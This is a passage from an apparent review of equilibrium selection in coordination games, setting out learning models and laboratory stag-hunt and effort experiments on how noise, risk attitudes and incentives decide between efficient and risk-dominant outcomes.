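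To find which outcome a large population selects, Binmore and Samuelson take the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a D player abandons D to the chance that a C player abandons C, and average it over every possible mix of players. If the average is positive, the population selects C. Here it is 0.027, so the population selects C although D is risk-dominant. If the chance of abandoning an option instead falls from 80% at a payoff of −2 to 20% at a payoff of 4, the average is −0.040 and the population selects D. When this chance falls in a straight line that passes through 50% at a payoff of 1, the population selects C if players who earn 4 abandon their option less than about 8% of the time, and D if they abandon it more often.

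Binmore and Samuelson prove more generally that learning again leads to the risk-dominant option when enough people change options for reasons unrelated to the game. They conclude that risk dominance applies to relatively unimportant games. Learning also leads to the risk-dominant option when the rule comes close to always keeping a better reply and always abandoning a worse one. The efficient outcome does best if the safe option gives a lower payoff when both players choose it than when only one does. Binmore and Samuelson mention that, of eight experimental games run by Straub, the efficient outcome prevailed only in the one with this feature.

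Players who aspire only to the safe outcome's payoff may abandon their options rarely enough to settle on the efficient outcome. If they then come to expect the efficient payoff, they are dissatisfied more often, which can move them to the safe outcome. In some games, no aspiration equals the payoff of the outcome it leads to.

These learners also need far less time. In an example with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.001, where a third of the players must choose the risk-dominant option before it becomes the better reply, the expected wait is about 300,000 periods, compared with about 10⁷² in the model of Mailath and colleagues. Dissatisfied learners need one copying mistake to bring back an option that nobody is using. Ordinary dissatisfaction can then lead enough other players to switch to it.

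Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, compares two learning rules for engineering problems such as sharing work among processors. In the plain rule, each learner keeps a probability for every option and raises the chosen option's probability in proportion to the payoff. Occasionally it chooses at random. The second rule adds an aspiration, which is the learner's running average payoff. A payoff below the aspiration raises the probability by much less, down to a small floor h.

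The test game is a stag hunt in which matching pays 5 on the efficient option and 4 on the safe one. After a mismatch, the player who chose the efficient option gets 1 and the other gets 3. Moving from one outcome to the other takes two switches, one by each player. Under the plain rule, the difficulty of establishing a switch is proportional to 1 divided by the switching player's new payoff. Leaving the efficient outcome has a difficulty of 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58, while leaving the safe one has a difficulty of 1/1 + 1/5 = 1.2, so the safe outcome lasts longer.

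With aspirations, the player who switches first is disappointed whether the payoff drops from 5 to 3 or from 4 to 1, and the difficulty of that switch is 1/h in both cases. The difference in deviation losses, on which risk dominance depends, therefore has no effect. The efficient outcome is selected because the second switch has a difficulty of 1/5 toward it and 1/4 toward the safe outcome. In Chasparis's simulations, the share of rounds at the efficient outcome approached 100% as runs grew longer, while plain learners rarely played it. The proof requires all payoffs to be positive, so one would have to add a constant to the payoffs in Guo's game before applying it.

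### Attitudes to risk

The models so far in this section change how players make mistakes or which payoffs they notice. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, instead change how they value an uncertain payoff. One player at a time revises, not knowing which member of the population will be the next opponent. The player values each option at

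(1/β)·ln(average of e^(β × payoff))

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. A positive β gives more weight to good results and describes a risk-seeking player, while a negative β gives more weight to bad ones. In Guo's game, C is a gamble between 4 and −2, and D is a much less risky one between 1 and 2.

| β | Value of C against a coin-tosser | Value of D against a coin-tosser | Share of others at C needed to prefer C |
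|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.15 | 1.48 | 69% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 1.52 | 45% |

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in games like this one, large populations select the efficient outcome if β is above a critical value and the safe outcome if it is below. For Guo's game the critical value is about 0.117 if all mistakes are equally likely and 0.175 if players make logit choices. Players at the lower value consider an even gamble between 4 and −2, which averages 1, as good as a certain 1.51. A moderate taste for risk is therefore enough for players to select the efficient outcome. Like λ, β depends on the units of the payoffs.

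Between 0.117 and 0.175, the two kinds of mistake select different outcomes, even though both are skew-symmetric. The steps out of one basin matched the steps out of the other when players used ordinary averages, but they no longer match here because the values of C and D don't change at a constant rate as more people play C.

Risk aversion can also stop players from selecting a risk-dominant option. If matching on C paid 8 in Guo's game, C would be both efficient and risk-dominant, but sufficiently risk-averse players would still select D, because C's worst payoff is −2 and D's is 1. Attitudes to risk make no difference if one option pays at least as much as the other both when players match and when they do not, and pays more in at least one of these cases. Large populations then select that option at every β. When there are more than two options and mistakes are equally likely, sufficiently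 risk-seeking players in a large population select the efficient outcome of any coordination game that has one.

### Unequal players and a third option

When the two sides of a game have different payoffs, skew symmetry no longer guarantees that error models agree. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) compares the models by assigning each mistake a number for how fast its probability vanishes as noise shrinks. For a mistake that loses an amount π, this number is 1 if all mistakes are equally likely, π under logit errors and π²/2 under probit errors. The outcome that is harder to leave is the one where these numbers have the larger sum over the mistakes in its most likely exit.

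These losses can favour different options for the two players, as in the game built earlier from Zhang's conditions. A row player loses 26 by deviating from C and 14 by deviating from D, while a column player loses 3 and 7. Suppose 100 row players meet random members of a group of 50 column players.

| | Fewest mistakes needed | Smallest total loss |
|---|---|---|
| To leave C | 30, by row players | 99 (33 column players lose 3 each) |
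| To leave D | 18, by column players | 126 (18 column players lose 7 each) |

If all mistakes are equally likely, C is harder to leave, and the players spend nearly all their time there in the limit. Under logit errors, they spend nearly all their time at D, because the column players lose so much less payoff from their mistakes that the number of mistakes needed matters less. With 100 players on each side, both kinds of error select D. The relative size of two groups can therefore determine whether the outcome is efficient or risk-dominant under one error model and have no effect under another.

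Different attitudes to risk in two populations can have a similar effect. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 that both wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. They ran 250 trials of 1,500 revisions for each setting, with all mistakes equally likely. As one population became more risk-seeking, more trials ended near the outcome it preferred. How risk-seeking it had to be for this to happen depended on the other population's attitude to risk.

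The error models can also give different results when the players are identical but have more than two options, as in Williams's three-option example. The following game shows how this can happen.

| Own choice | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 5 |

C is efficient, and without E it would also be risk-dominant. E always earns less than D, so players choose it only by mistake. But C earns nothing against E, so if just over a third of a large population plays E by mistake, D becomes the better reply for everyone else. For the population to leave D, 40% of the players must make mistakes. If all mistakes are equally likely, the population therefore spends most of its time at D.

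When everyone else plays C, choosing E loses 9 in payoff, whereas choosing D loses only 3. Logit players hardly ever make the larger mistake, so their easiest way out of C is through D, which requires 60% of them to make mistakes. In a population of 100, the losses add up to about 90 on the way out of C, compared with about 40 on the way out of D, so the population spends most of its time at C.

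## Laboratory experiments on group outcomes

Experimenters cannot set λ, which measures how accurately people choose, but they can change the payoffs. Under the logit rule, larger payoff differences have the same effect as a higher λ. Experimenters can therefore use groups of paid volunteers to test the theory's predictions about noise, provided that the volunteers' λ does not change with the stakes.

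### Three games with the same best replies

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) took this approach in *Optimization incentives and coordination failure in laboratory stag hunt games*. They compared three games in which C is the efficient option and D the risk-dominant one. In the last column, p is the probability that the opponent plays D.

| Incentive | C against C | C against D | D against C | D against D | C's average lead over D |
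|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 10 − 50p |
| Middle | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 5 − 25p |
| Weak | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 3 − 15p |

C pays the same in all three games, and in each it is the better reply only if the opponent plays D less than 20% of the time. A theory based only on best replies therefore predicts the same behavior in all three. The games differ in the optimization premium, which is how much more the better reply earns than the worse one for a given belief about the opponent. For a player who expects D 30% of the time, the premium is 5 in the strong-incentive game, 2.5 in the middle one and 1.5 in the weak one. The coefficients 50, 25 and 15 measure the premium's overall size, and each is the sum of the game's two deviation losses.

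The 192 players formed 24 groups of eight, with eight groups for each game. Every group played 75 rounds, and players met a randomly chosen member of their own group in each round.

For learners who average payoffs and count forgone payoffs in full, the rest points solve

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λm(p − 0.2)))

where m is 50, 25 or 15. The tangency condition from Guo's game becomes λm·p(1 − p) = 1, which puts the loss of the efficient rest point at p = 0.054 and λm = 19.6. The efficient outcome therefore needs a λ above 0.39 in the strong-incentive game, 0.78 in the middle one and 1.31 in the weak one. At λ = 1, in the payoff units of the table, it is missing only from the game with the weakest incentives.

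The results were in the opposite order. In round 75, 3 of the 64 players (5%) chose C in the strong-incentive game, 16 of 64 (25%) in the middle one and 28 of 64 (44%) in the weak one.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) and *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) later pooled these data with other experiments. Together, their figures imply the first-round shares below. The last two columns give the share of C in logit equilibrium.

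| Incentive | C in round 1 | C in round 75 | Equilibrium at λ = 1 | Equilibrium at λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 53% | 5% | over 99.9%, or under 0.1% | 5% |
| Middle | 70% | 25% | 99%, or under 0.1% | 25% |
| Weak | 64% | 44% | under 0.1% | 38% |

### Why weak incentives went with more efficient play

The prediction for λ = 1 fails, but the last column shows that a much lower accuracy, λ = 0.08, reproduces the order of the results and most of their size. At that value, each of the three games has a single rest point, where players lean toward D, and no efficient one. Players lean less toward D when the incentives are weaker because their choices are closer to random, so in this range more noise means more C. The match is weak evidence because 0.08 was chosen to fit the data, but it is almost exact for two of the games and off by six percentage points for the third.

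This account explains the differences between groups less well. Silva reports a standard deviation of 0.33 across the 24 groups' final shares of C. It would have been about 0.22 if players had chosen independently, with the average probabilities for their game. Members of the same group therefore chose more alike than a single noisy rest point can explain, and some groups must have kept playing C while others abandoned it.

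Another explanation is that D was already the better reply, on average, when play began. In round 1, 47% of players chose D in the strong-incentive game, 30% in the middle one and 36% in the weak one. All three figures are above the 20% at which D becomes the better reply, so even perfectly accurate players would have moved toward it. Whether an efficient rest point existed therefore made little difference to a typical group, but the incentives could still affect how fast the group left C.

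Stronger incentives should speed that up. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004) model players who move toward higher payoffs, with random errors, and move faster when they gain more by moving. Scaling up the payoffs makes these players move faster, but adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. D's average lead at the first-round shares was 13.4 in the strong-incentive game, compared with 2.4 in each of the other two games. Slow learning can therefore account for the especially rapid loss of C in the strong-incentive game, but it explains the gap between the other two games less well, at least at the start.

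The decline in C had slowed a great deal by the end. Silva finds that, across all three games, C fell from 62% of choices in round 1 to 35% a quarter of the way through, 31% at the halfway point, 27% at three-quarters and 24% in the final round. Groups still choosing C in round 75 might have given it up later, but at this pace that would have taken many more rounds.

In a group of only eight, chance mistakes could also move play from one outcome to the other. Two players at D make up 25% of the group, enough to make D the better reply to the group's shares, whereas a group at D needs seven players at C before C becomes the better reply. Chance mistakes are therefore more likely to move a group from C to D than from D to C in every game. Under the logit rule, however, mistakes are more common when they reduce a player's payoff less, so groups should have left C fastest in the weak-incentive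 game. C lasted longest in that game, which chance mistakes cannot explain, although they can explain why C declined.

The games also differ in how much a group gains by coordinating on C rather than D. Matching on C always earns 45, but matching on D earns 40, 20 or 12, so a group at D gives up 5 in the strong-incentive game, 25 in the middle one and 33 in the weak one. A logit player does not respond to this difference because it compares C and D against the same opponent. Players with an aspiration would respond, since they might be satisfied with 40 but keep looking for something better at 12. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) also reports error-prone learning together with efficient play, in a simulation where the learners do not know the payoffs.

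Individual behaviour supports one part of the logit account, that people choose more accurately when payoff differences are larger. Battalio and colleagues found that players chose the better reply more often, and responded more to what had happened earlier, when the optimization premium was larger. This finding does not establish whether the premium also caused the order of the group outcomes.

### Separating incentives from the reward for efficiency

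Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen (2012) tried to separate the premium from the riskiness ratio, which varied along with it. Their paper, first circulated as *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, defines this ratio as the difference between D's two payoffs divided by the difference between C's two payoffs. A low ratio means that D is much safer than C. The ratio is 0.11 in Battalio's strong-incentive game, 0.44 in the middle one and 0.67 in the weak one, so the game with the largest premium also has the safest D.

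They also used 24 groups of eight and 75 rounds. One of their games was Battalio's weak-incentive game. Another had the same premium but a riskiness ratio of only 0.25, and players chose C much less often. The third game kept the ratio at 0.25 but had a larger premium, which made no difference to how often players chose C. A larger premium again made individual players more likely to choose the better reply and more sensitive to the history of play.

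The comparison at a ratio of 0.25 is a purer test of accuracy than the comparison among Battalio's games. Its two games have the same payoffs apart from scale and perhaps an added constant, so all payoff differences are multiplied by the same factor. In a logit model, this is equivalent to changing λ. Battalio's games are not scaled copies of each other, because the gain from efficiency shrinks as the premium grows.

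The absence of an effect is only weak evidence that scale does not matter. Each game had eight groups, and the groups varied widely (Silva reports a standard deviation of 0.35 in the last round), so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points. Even so, given this finding, the premium is no longer the obvious explanation for Battalio's results.

The effect of the riskiness ratio also has two interpretations. In Battalio's weak-incentive game, the deviation losses are 3 at C and 12 at D, and matching on C pays 33 more than matching on D. In the game that Dubois and colleagues paired with it, the losses are the same, but matching on C pays only 8 more. With the losses fixed, the riskiness ratio depends only on this gain. Players may have chosen C less often in the second game because D was relatively safer, or because coordinating on C gained them less.

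Silva discusses two games that can be used to tell these apart. The gain from matching on C instead of D is 1 in one game and 71 in the other, but both games have deviation losses of 11 at C and 13 at D and a riskiness ratio of 0.71. Logit equilibrium, risk dominance, the premium and the riskiness ratio therefore all predict the same behaviour in the two games.

| Gain from matching on C | C in round 1 | C in round 75 |
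|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 50% |
| 71 | 81% | 88% |

The difference suggests that people care how much better the efficient outcome is, even when it doesn't affect which option is the better reply or by how much. But only four groups played each game, and groups playing the same game could end up making very different choices. In the game with the small gain, everyone in one group chose C in round 75, almost everyone in another chose D, and the other two groups were split about evenly.

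Silva builds this idea into a measure called relative salience, which compares the appeal of C's best payoff with that of D's safety. In data from ten experiments, it predicts final-round choices better than the premium, the riskiness ratio or the size of D's basin. The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because Silva counts 65 sessions from Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, which had only 24. People who played several games at once appear in the data once for each game.

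### Basin size and risk dominance across experiments

Dal Bó and colleagues define the basin of C as the range of beliefs for which C is the better reply. The basin can be any size, whereas risk dominance only divides games into two classes, according to whether the basin of C exceeds 50%. In all three of Battalio's games, the basin of C is 20%, so C is not risk-dominant.

The pooled data cover eight experiments, 18 treatments and 970 people. In round 8, the last that all the experiments reached, players were 46 percentage points more likely to choose C when it was risk-dominant. This difference disappears once the analysis controls for basin size. A basin 10 percentage points larger is then associated with a rise of about 18 percentage points in the share of players choosing C, whichever option is risk-dominant. In round 1, basin size had no clear effect of its own, so its influence grew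 with experience.

Basin size leaves much about group outcomes unexplained. C has a basin of 20% in all the treatments below. Losses are multiples of the gain from matching on C instead of D.

| Game | Loss from leaving C | Loss from leaving D | C in round 1 | C in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalio, weak incentive (also used by Dubois) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| Battalio, middle incentive | 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
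| Dubois, the other two games | 0.375 | 1.5 | 72% | 55% |
| Three other experiments | 1 | 4 | 41% | 13% |
| Battalio, strong incentive | 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

C was more common when the losses were small compared with the gain, with one exception. In the three experiments in the fourth row, the same two people met at most twice. In Battalio's and Dubois's groups of eight, each pair could expect to meet almost 11 times over 75 rounds. Dal Bó and colleagues note that C was more common when the same people were likely to meet more often, which may explain the exception. Repeated meetings also give players a reason to look ahead and encourage a partner to choose C, and the learning rules in the earlier sections do not include this kind of planning.

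Results can differ between laboratories even when the game is the same. The pooled figures imply that 64% of Battalio's players chose C in the first round of the weak-incentive game, compared with 86% of Dubois's.

Most of the older experiments had basins between 20% and 33%, and C was risk-dominant in only two treatments. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 70 people played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Matching on C always paid 90 points and matching on D always paid 60. The payoffs after a mismatch varied, which gave basins for C from 9% to 76%. Five of the 16 games show the main results:

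| C against D | D against C | Basin of C | C in round 1 | C in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 65 | 33% | 44% | 10% |
| 20 | 45 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 30 | 45 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 40 | 25 | 76% | 84% | 97% |

Only 40% of players chose C in round 15 of the third game, although C is risk-dominant there. Half chose C in the first game, where D is strongly risk-dominant. Across all 16 games, basin size mattered a lot when C was risk-dominant and very little when it was not. The pooled data do not show such a sharp change, so the idea that a larger basin steadily produces more C fits some designs better than others.

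The first game is also relevant to Battalio's result. It has the weakest incentives of the 16, with deviation losses of 5 and 20. The gain from matching on C is 30 in every game, so an unusually large reward for efficiency cannot explain the first game's high share of C. People were not simply choosing at random either, because some sessions reached high rates of C.

Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the results either. In another 70-person treatment, points determined the chance of winning $35, so a player with 60 points had a 60% chance. Anyone who wants the prize should then maximise their average points, whatever their attitude to risk. By round 15, none of the 16 games differed significantly from the same game in the treatment that paid in cash. This suggests that variation in risk attitudes mattered little in these games, though it doesn't contradict the theoretical result that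 risk-seeking players can select the efficient outcome.

More people chose C when Dal Bó and colleagues gave new groups only one game, so playing several games at once did matter. In a game where the basin of C was 38%, the share of people choosing C rose to high levels with experience, whereas it had fallen to 20% among people who played the same game alongside 15 others. A version with five options per player gave results similar to those of the single two-option game, so the number of options probably didn't cause the difference. In round 1 of the 16-game treatments, people chose C more often in games shown next to ones with larger basins for C. They seem to have carried their expectations over from one game to another.

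People may also arrive with lasting differences. *Coordination and Cooperation*, a recent experimental paper, finds that people who choose the efficient option in a stag hunt are more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. A group of eight with a few more of these people could start on the other side of a dividing point, even if everyone learned the same way.

### Games with many effort levels

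In a two-option game, a group can only move from one matching outcome to the other. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) gave players seven effort levels in *Tacit coordination games, strategic uncertainty, and coordination failure*. Each player's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. Any common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who works harder than the others pays for wasted effort, and one who works less lowers the minimum for everyone.

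Raising effort by one step costs a player 10 cents and returns 20 cents only if everyone else chooses an effort above the player's current level. A player should therefore raise effort only if the chance of this is greater than 50%. In a group of 15, even if each of the other 14 players independently has a 95% chance of choosing a higher effort, the chance that they all do is only 49%.

The groups had 14 to 16 members. In round 1, 31% of the players chose the highest effort and only 2% the lowest, but within ten rounds more than three-quarters chose the lowest. Some groups then played a version in which effort was free, and 96% of their members chose the highest level by the end. When the cost returned, effort collapsed again, even though these groups had just coordinated on the efficient outcome.

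Pairs did better, and two people who played together repeatedly usually reached the efficient outcome. When partners changed randomly, effort drifted slowly with no clear trend. In a 1991 experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues made payoffs depend on the median effort in groups of nine. Every group settled at its first-round median, which varied between groups and was usually inefficient.

*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) explains these results with a learning rule in which noise fades. Each player's next effort is a weighted average of the player's last effort and the group's last minimum or median, plus a random shock and sometimes a common trend. The shocks reflect players' different guesses about what the others will do. Crawford's estimates suggest that the shocks start large and shrink to zero as players learn to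 predict each other.

The shocks pull effort down when the minimum sets the payoffs, but not when the median does. If the efforts of 15 people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step, the lowest is on average about 1.7 steps below the mean. Players who adjust toward the minimum therefore move down, and new shocks put the next minimum lower still. The median of the same efforts is on average equal to the mean, so adjusting toward it creates no downward pull. Once the shocks have died out, the group stays at the effort level it has reached.

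In Crawford's account, the mistakes and guesses of the first few rounds permanently affect a group's outcome, even though the players hardly make mistakes by the end. Neither a logit equilibrium with constant accuracy nor a long-run distribution that is independent of the starting point allows for this. Crawford also finds that plain reinforcement learning would adjust about ten times more slowly than the players did, probably because the players understood which efforts were good replies.

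History can also help groups reach the efficient outcome. In a 1993 version of the median game, 18 people bid in each round for nine places. All eight groups bid the price up to a level that they could earn back only in the efficient equilibrium, and then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. People who paid so much evidently expected high efforts, and the others could infer this from the price.

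### When effort becomes more costly

Changing the cost of effort gives another test of the logit model. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) reports an experiment in which two players each choose an effort between 110 and 170, including fractions. Each player earns, in pennies, the lower of the two efforts minus their own effort times a cost c. When c is between 0 and 1, each player's best reply is to match the other's effort. Changing c within this range therefore has no effect on the Nash equilibria, or on any learning process in which players only move toward the best reply to the previous round.

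The cost of a unit of effort, c, affects which mistakes lose a player more. Choosing one unit more than the other player wastes c, while choosing one unit less loses 1 − c. With only two effort levels, the lower one is risk-dominant if c is above one half.

With a continuous range of efforts, let F(e) be the probability that the other player chooses less than e, and f(e) the density of efforts there. A slightly higher effort raises the minimum only if the other player is above e, which has probability 1 − F(e). In logit equilibrium, the density therefore satisfies

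f′(e)/f(e) = λ(1 − F(e) − c)

The density rises with effort as long as the chance that the other player chooses a higher effort exceeds the cost c, and then falls. It peaks where F(e) = 1 − c, so three-quarters of efforts lie below the most common one if c = 1/4, and one-quarter do if c = 3/4.

This equation has exactly one solution for any finite λ, and efforts fall as c rises. In this game, even slight noise reduces a range of Nash equilibria to a single logit equilibrium, whereas Guo's game has two stable outcomes until noise is fairly large.

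Goeree and Holt ran three sessions at each cost, each with ten people randomly paired for ten rounds. Efforts under both costs began near the middle of the range but soon diverged.

| Cost of effort | Average effort in rounds 8–10, by session | All sessions | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151, 166, 159 | 159 | 154 |
| 3/4 | 131, 112, 135 | 126 | 126 |

The direction of the change supports the logit prediction and is evidence against theories that ignore the cost of mistakes. The close fit is weaker evidence, because Goeree and Holt estimated the error parameter from these same rounds. Their estimate of 7.4 corresponds to a λ of about 0.14 per penny. The sessions also differed more than the model allows. In the session that ended at 112, efforts were already unusually low in the first three rounds.

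A stricter test used the same error parameter to predict new games with three players. When the lowest effort set the payoff, the predicted averages were 154 for a cost of 1/10 and 129 for a cost of 1/2. The high-cost session ended close to its prediction. In the low-cost session, everyone reached the maximum of 170 after round 7 and stayed there, with no visible errors. When the median set the payoff, the results were:

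| Cost of effort | Predicted average | Observed average in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The model predicts the order correctly, but real groups went further toward the extremes. This fits Crawford's account, in which people become more accurate as their group settles down. If so, a single λ is too low for the final rounds, even if it describes the earlier ones well.

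The model also gives a rough way to compare other effort games. With n players whose payoffs depend on the lowest effort, and a cost of c per unit of effort, the potential at a common effort e is e(1 − nc). The highest effort maximises the potential if nc is below 1, and the lowest if nc is above 1. In the original large groups, nc was 7 to 8 when effort was costly and zero when it was free, both far from 1. In the randomly changing pairs, nc was exactly 1, and those were the sessions in which effort had no clear trend.

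### What tens of rounds can show about the long run

A laboratory session is rarely long enough to show the long-run shares that random-process models predict. Suppose that eight players in one of Battalio's games always aim for the better reply to the group's last round but choose the other option by mistake 5% of the time. The group can leave C after two mistakes in the same round, which takes 17 rounds on average to happen. Leaving D requires seven mistakes in the same round, which takes about 170 million rounds on average.

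A session of 75 rounds would nearly always be long enough to show C collapsing in such a group, but never long enough to show it recovering. If most groups end at D, the efficient outcome may not have existed at their level of noise, they may have started in D's basin, or an accident may have moved them there. These explanations imply different things about noise, but the final shares alone can't distinguish them, and steady averages don't help much. In two additional sessions of 20 rounds, Goeree and Holt saw no further movement toward the extremes after round 6 or 7, but this only shows that the groups had settled for the time being.

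Groups that had just played with free effort started at the efficient outcome, but they could not sustain high effort once it became costly. This is stronger evidence that an efficient outcome cannot last than any experiment in which people begin with mixed choices. But it doesn't show that the outcome no longer existed. If each player has a 96% chance of choosing the highest effort, there is only a 56% chance that 14 others all do, so a few extra doubts would be enough to push a group out of a very small basin of attraction.

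Longer sessions do not always favour the safe outcome. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, review an experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart that divided similar total earnings among more rounds of an effort game. Each attempt at a higher effort then cost less, and groups coordinated more efficiently, though not all reached the best outcome. In another experiment, groups with 101 effort levels and twice as many rounds also gradually raised their effort in some treatments. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure to reach the efficient outcome is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. The early effort experiments had large groups, few rounds and coarse choices, and most of the stag hunts in the pooled data had a small basin for C, so the frequency of failure in these studies is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

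## Laboratory measurements of mistakes and memory

Records of individual choices are more direct evidence of mistakes and memory than group outcomes are. They show how often people choose the worse reply, whether they do so less often when it lowers their payoff more, and how long a past round keeps influencing their choices. In the equations of average play, these quantities determine whether an efficient outcome exists.

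### How often people choose the worse reply

In *A Behavioral Study of "Noise" in Coordination Games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had people play a coordination game repeatedly on a network without telling them how the network was arranged or what the other participants earned. People made the best reply to the previous round in 96% of their choices. The other choices, which this literature calls deviations, were rarer when they meant giving up more payoff, and they varied with the player's recent payoffs in a way that resembles trial and error. Some people deviated more than others, but Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations came in clusters.

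Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, gave players more information and a wider range of payoffs. In Hong Kong, 240 students played in 12 groups of 20 for 200 rounds. Each group contained two types of player, A and B. In every round, each player picked option a or option b to use with all 19 others. Everyone wants to match, but the types have different favourites. In the first of three games, A players earn 57 points when everyone chooses a and 43 when everyone chooses b, while B players earn 33 and 67. All-a, all-b and a split in which each type uses its favourite are all equilibria. Between rounds, players saw only their own last payoff and how many people had just chosen each option.

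The players deviated from the best reply to the previous round in 7.61% of their choices. The rate was 5.73% in Game 2, 6.35% in Game 3 and 10.76% in Game 1, where one very unstable session raised it. The rate fell clearly over the rounds. If 20 people each deviate independently 7.61% of the time, all of them make the best reply in only about one round in five.

### Costly mistakes and hopeful ones

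Logit choice implies that people deviate less often when they would lose more by deviating. The table gives the deviation rates Lim and Neary measured for each type and the points a player would lose by deviating alone while everyone else chose the same option.

| Game | Best reply | Type A: loss | Type A: deviation rate | Type B: loss | Type B: deviation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 57 | 2% | 33 | 21% |
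| 1 | b | 43 | 16% | 67 | 9% |
| 2 | a | 58 | 1% | 29 | 18% |
| 2 | b | 42 | 79% | 71 | 5% |
| 3 | a | 58 | 7% | 20 | 35% |
| 3 | b | 42 | 13% | 80 | 1% |

In every row, the type with less to lose deviated more. That type would also prefer the other outcome, so Lim and Neary conclude that people deviate on purpose, toward the option they hope to establish. In this game, their explanation and one based on the size of the loss nearly always predict the same behavior, because the players who dislike an outcome are also the ones who lose least by leaving it.

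Lim and Neary reject the logit explanation based on a regression, run for each session, that includes the payoff of the best reply and the payoff of the deviation as separate terms. Under logit choice, deviations should fall with the first and rise with the second, and no session clearly showed both. This test is weaker than it appears because, for a given type and best reply, both payoffs depend only on how many others chose a, and one falls in proportion as the other rises. The regression can separate them only by comparing types or outcomes, and it also contains a term for type. In the combined data, people deviated less as the payoff of the best reply rose, which for a given type and best reply always means a larger loss from deviating.

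The regression doesn't clearly support the idea of hopeful deviations either. In Games 1 and 3, its type terms have the opposite sign to the one Lim and Neary describe in their text.

In later experiments, reported in *Conventional Contracts, Intentional Behavior and Logit Choice*, Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton (2018) found that deviations depended on payoffs and also leaned toward the outcome that the deviating player preferred. Battalio and colleagues had found that people chose better replies more often when the optimization premium was larger. Together with the results of Mäs and Nax, these findings make a fairly good case that costly mistakes are rarer.

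The size of the payoff loss cannot be the only influence on mistakes, though. In Game 2, A players chose a 79% of the time when b was the better reply, but a logit player never picks the worse option more than half the time. Those rounds were probably few, since the groups in that game settled at all-a, and some players may have been slow to switch. But in exit surveys, some of Lim and Neary's participants said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current state.

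If people do this in a stag hunt, it favours the efficient option. All players prefer the outcome in which everyone chooses C, so they have a reason to try C when the group is at D but not to try D when it is at C. Mistakes would then be more common at D, which can keep play at C for most of the long run. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players settled on the efficient outcome even though it was not risk-dominant. Players' reactions to deviations from an established outcome were also evidence against the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant outcome.

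In 1997, Van Huyck and colleagues ran a game in which seven players each choose a number from 1 to 14, and payoffs depend on a player's own number and the group's median. The game has an equilibrium where everyone chooses 3 and earns 60, and another where everyone chooses 12 and earns 112. According to the payoffs that Camerer and colleagues reprint, a player who moves away from either equilibrium loses 2 for one step, 8 for two steps and 18 for three. Logit players with the same accuracy should therefore scatter equally around both. In the later rounds, people's choices clustered more tightly around 12, the efficient equilibrium. They may have been more careful there, although groups heading for 3 may just have taken longer to arrive.

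### Deviations that come in runs

Lim and Neary's players were far more likely to deviate if they had just done so. In Game 2, the chance was 46% after a deviation and 3% after a best reply. Lim and Neary take this as another sign that the deviations were intentional, but a few unusual people would produce nearly the same figures. Suppose two players in each group of 20 choose at random in every round, and the other 18 deviate 0.8% of the time. The overall deviation rate would then match the 5.73% that Lim and Neary measured. The chance of a deviation would be 44% after a deviation and 3.4% after a best reply, although nobody is trying to signal anything. The software may have added to the effect, because it repeated a player's last choice whenever they missed the time limit, which was ten seconds for most of the session.

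Whatever their cause, runs of deviations matter for partners who remember more than one round, because a single deviation hardly affects a learner with a long memory but three in a row can. At the Game 2 rates, three in a row begin in about 1.2% of rounds, compared with 0.02% if each deviation were independent of the last.

Deviations must also have clustered within groups. Leaving all-a in Game 1 takes seven deviations in the same round, and leaving all-b takes nine. If everyone had deviated independently at that game's average rate, a group would have left all-a about once in 280 rounds and all-b about once in 9,400. It would soon have left the split outcome, which takes only three deviations, but would then usually have stayed in the same basin for the rest of the session. The actual groups in Game 1 moved between basins 5 to 27 times in 200 rounds. Some of this movement came early, when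 people deviated most. More of it probably came from players who were slow to follow a change, since they count as deviating and can keep a group near a border between basins.

Models that treat mistakes as independent would therefore overstate how long these outcomes last. Clustered mistakes can also move a group away from the risk-dominant option, so play does not necessarily move toward it faster.

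### Measured accuracy against the threshold

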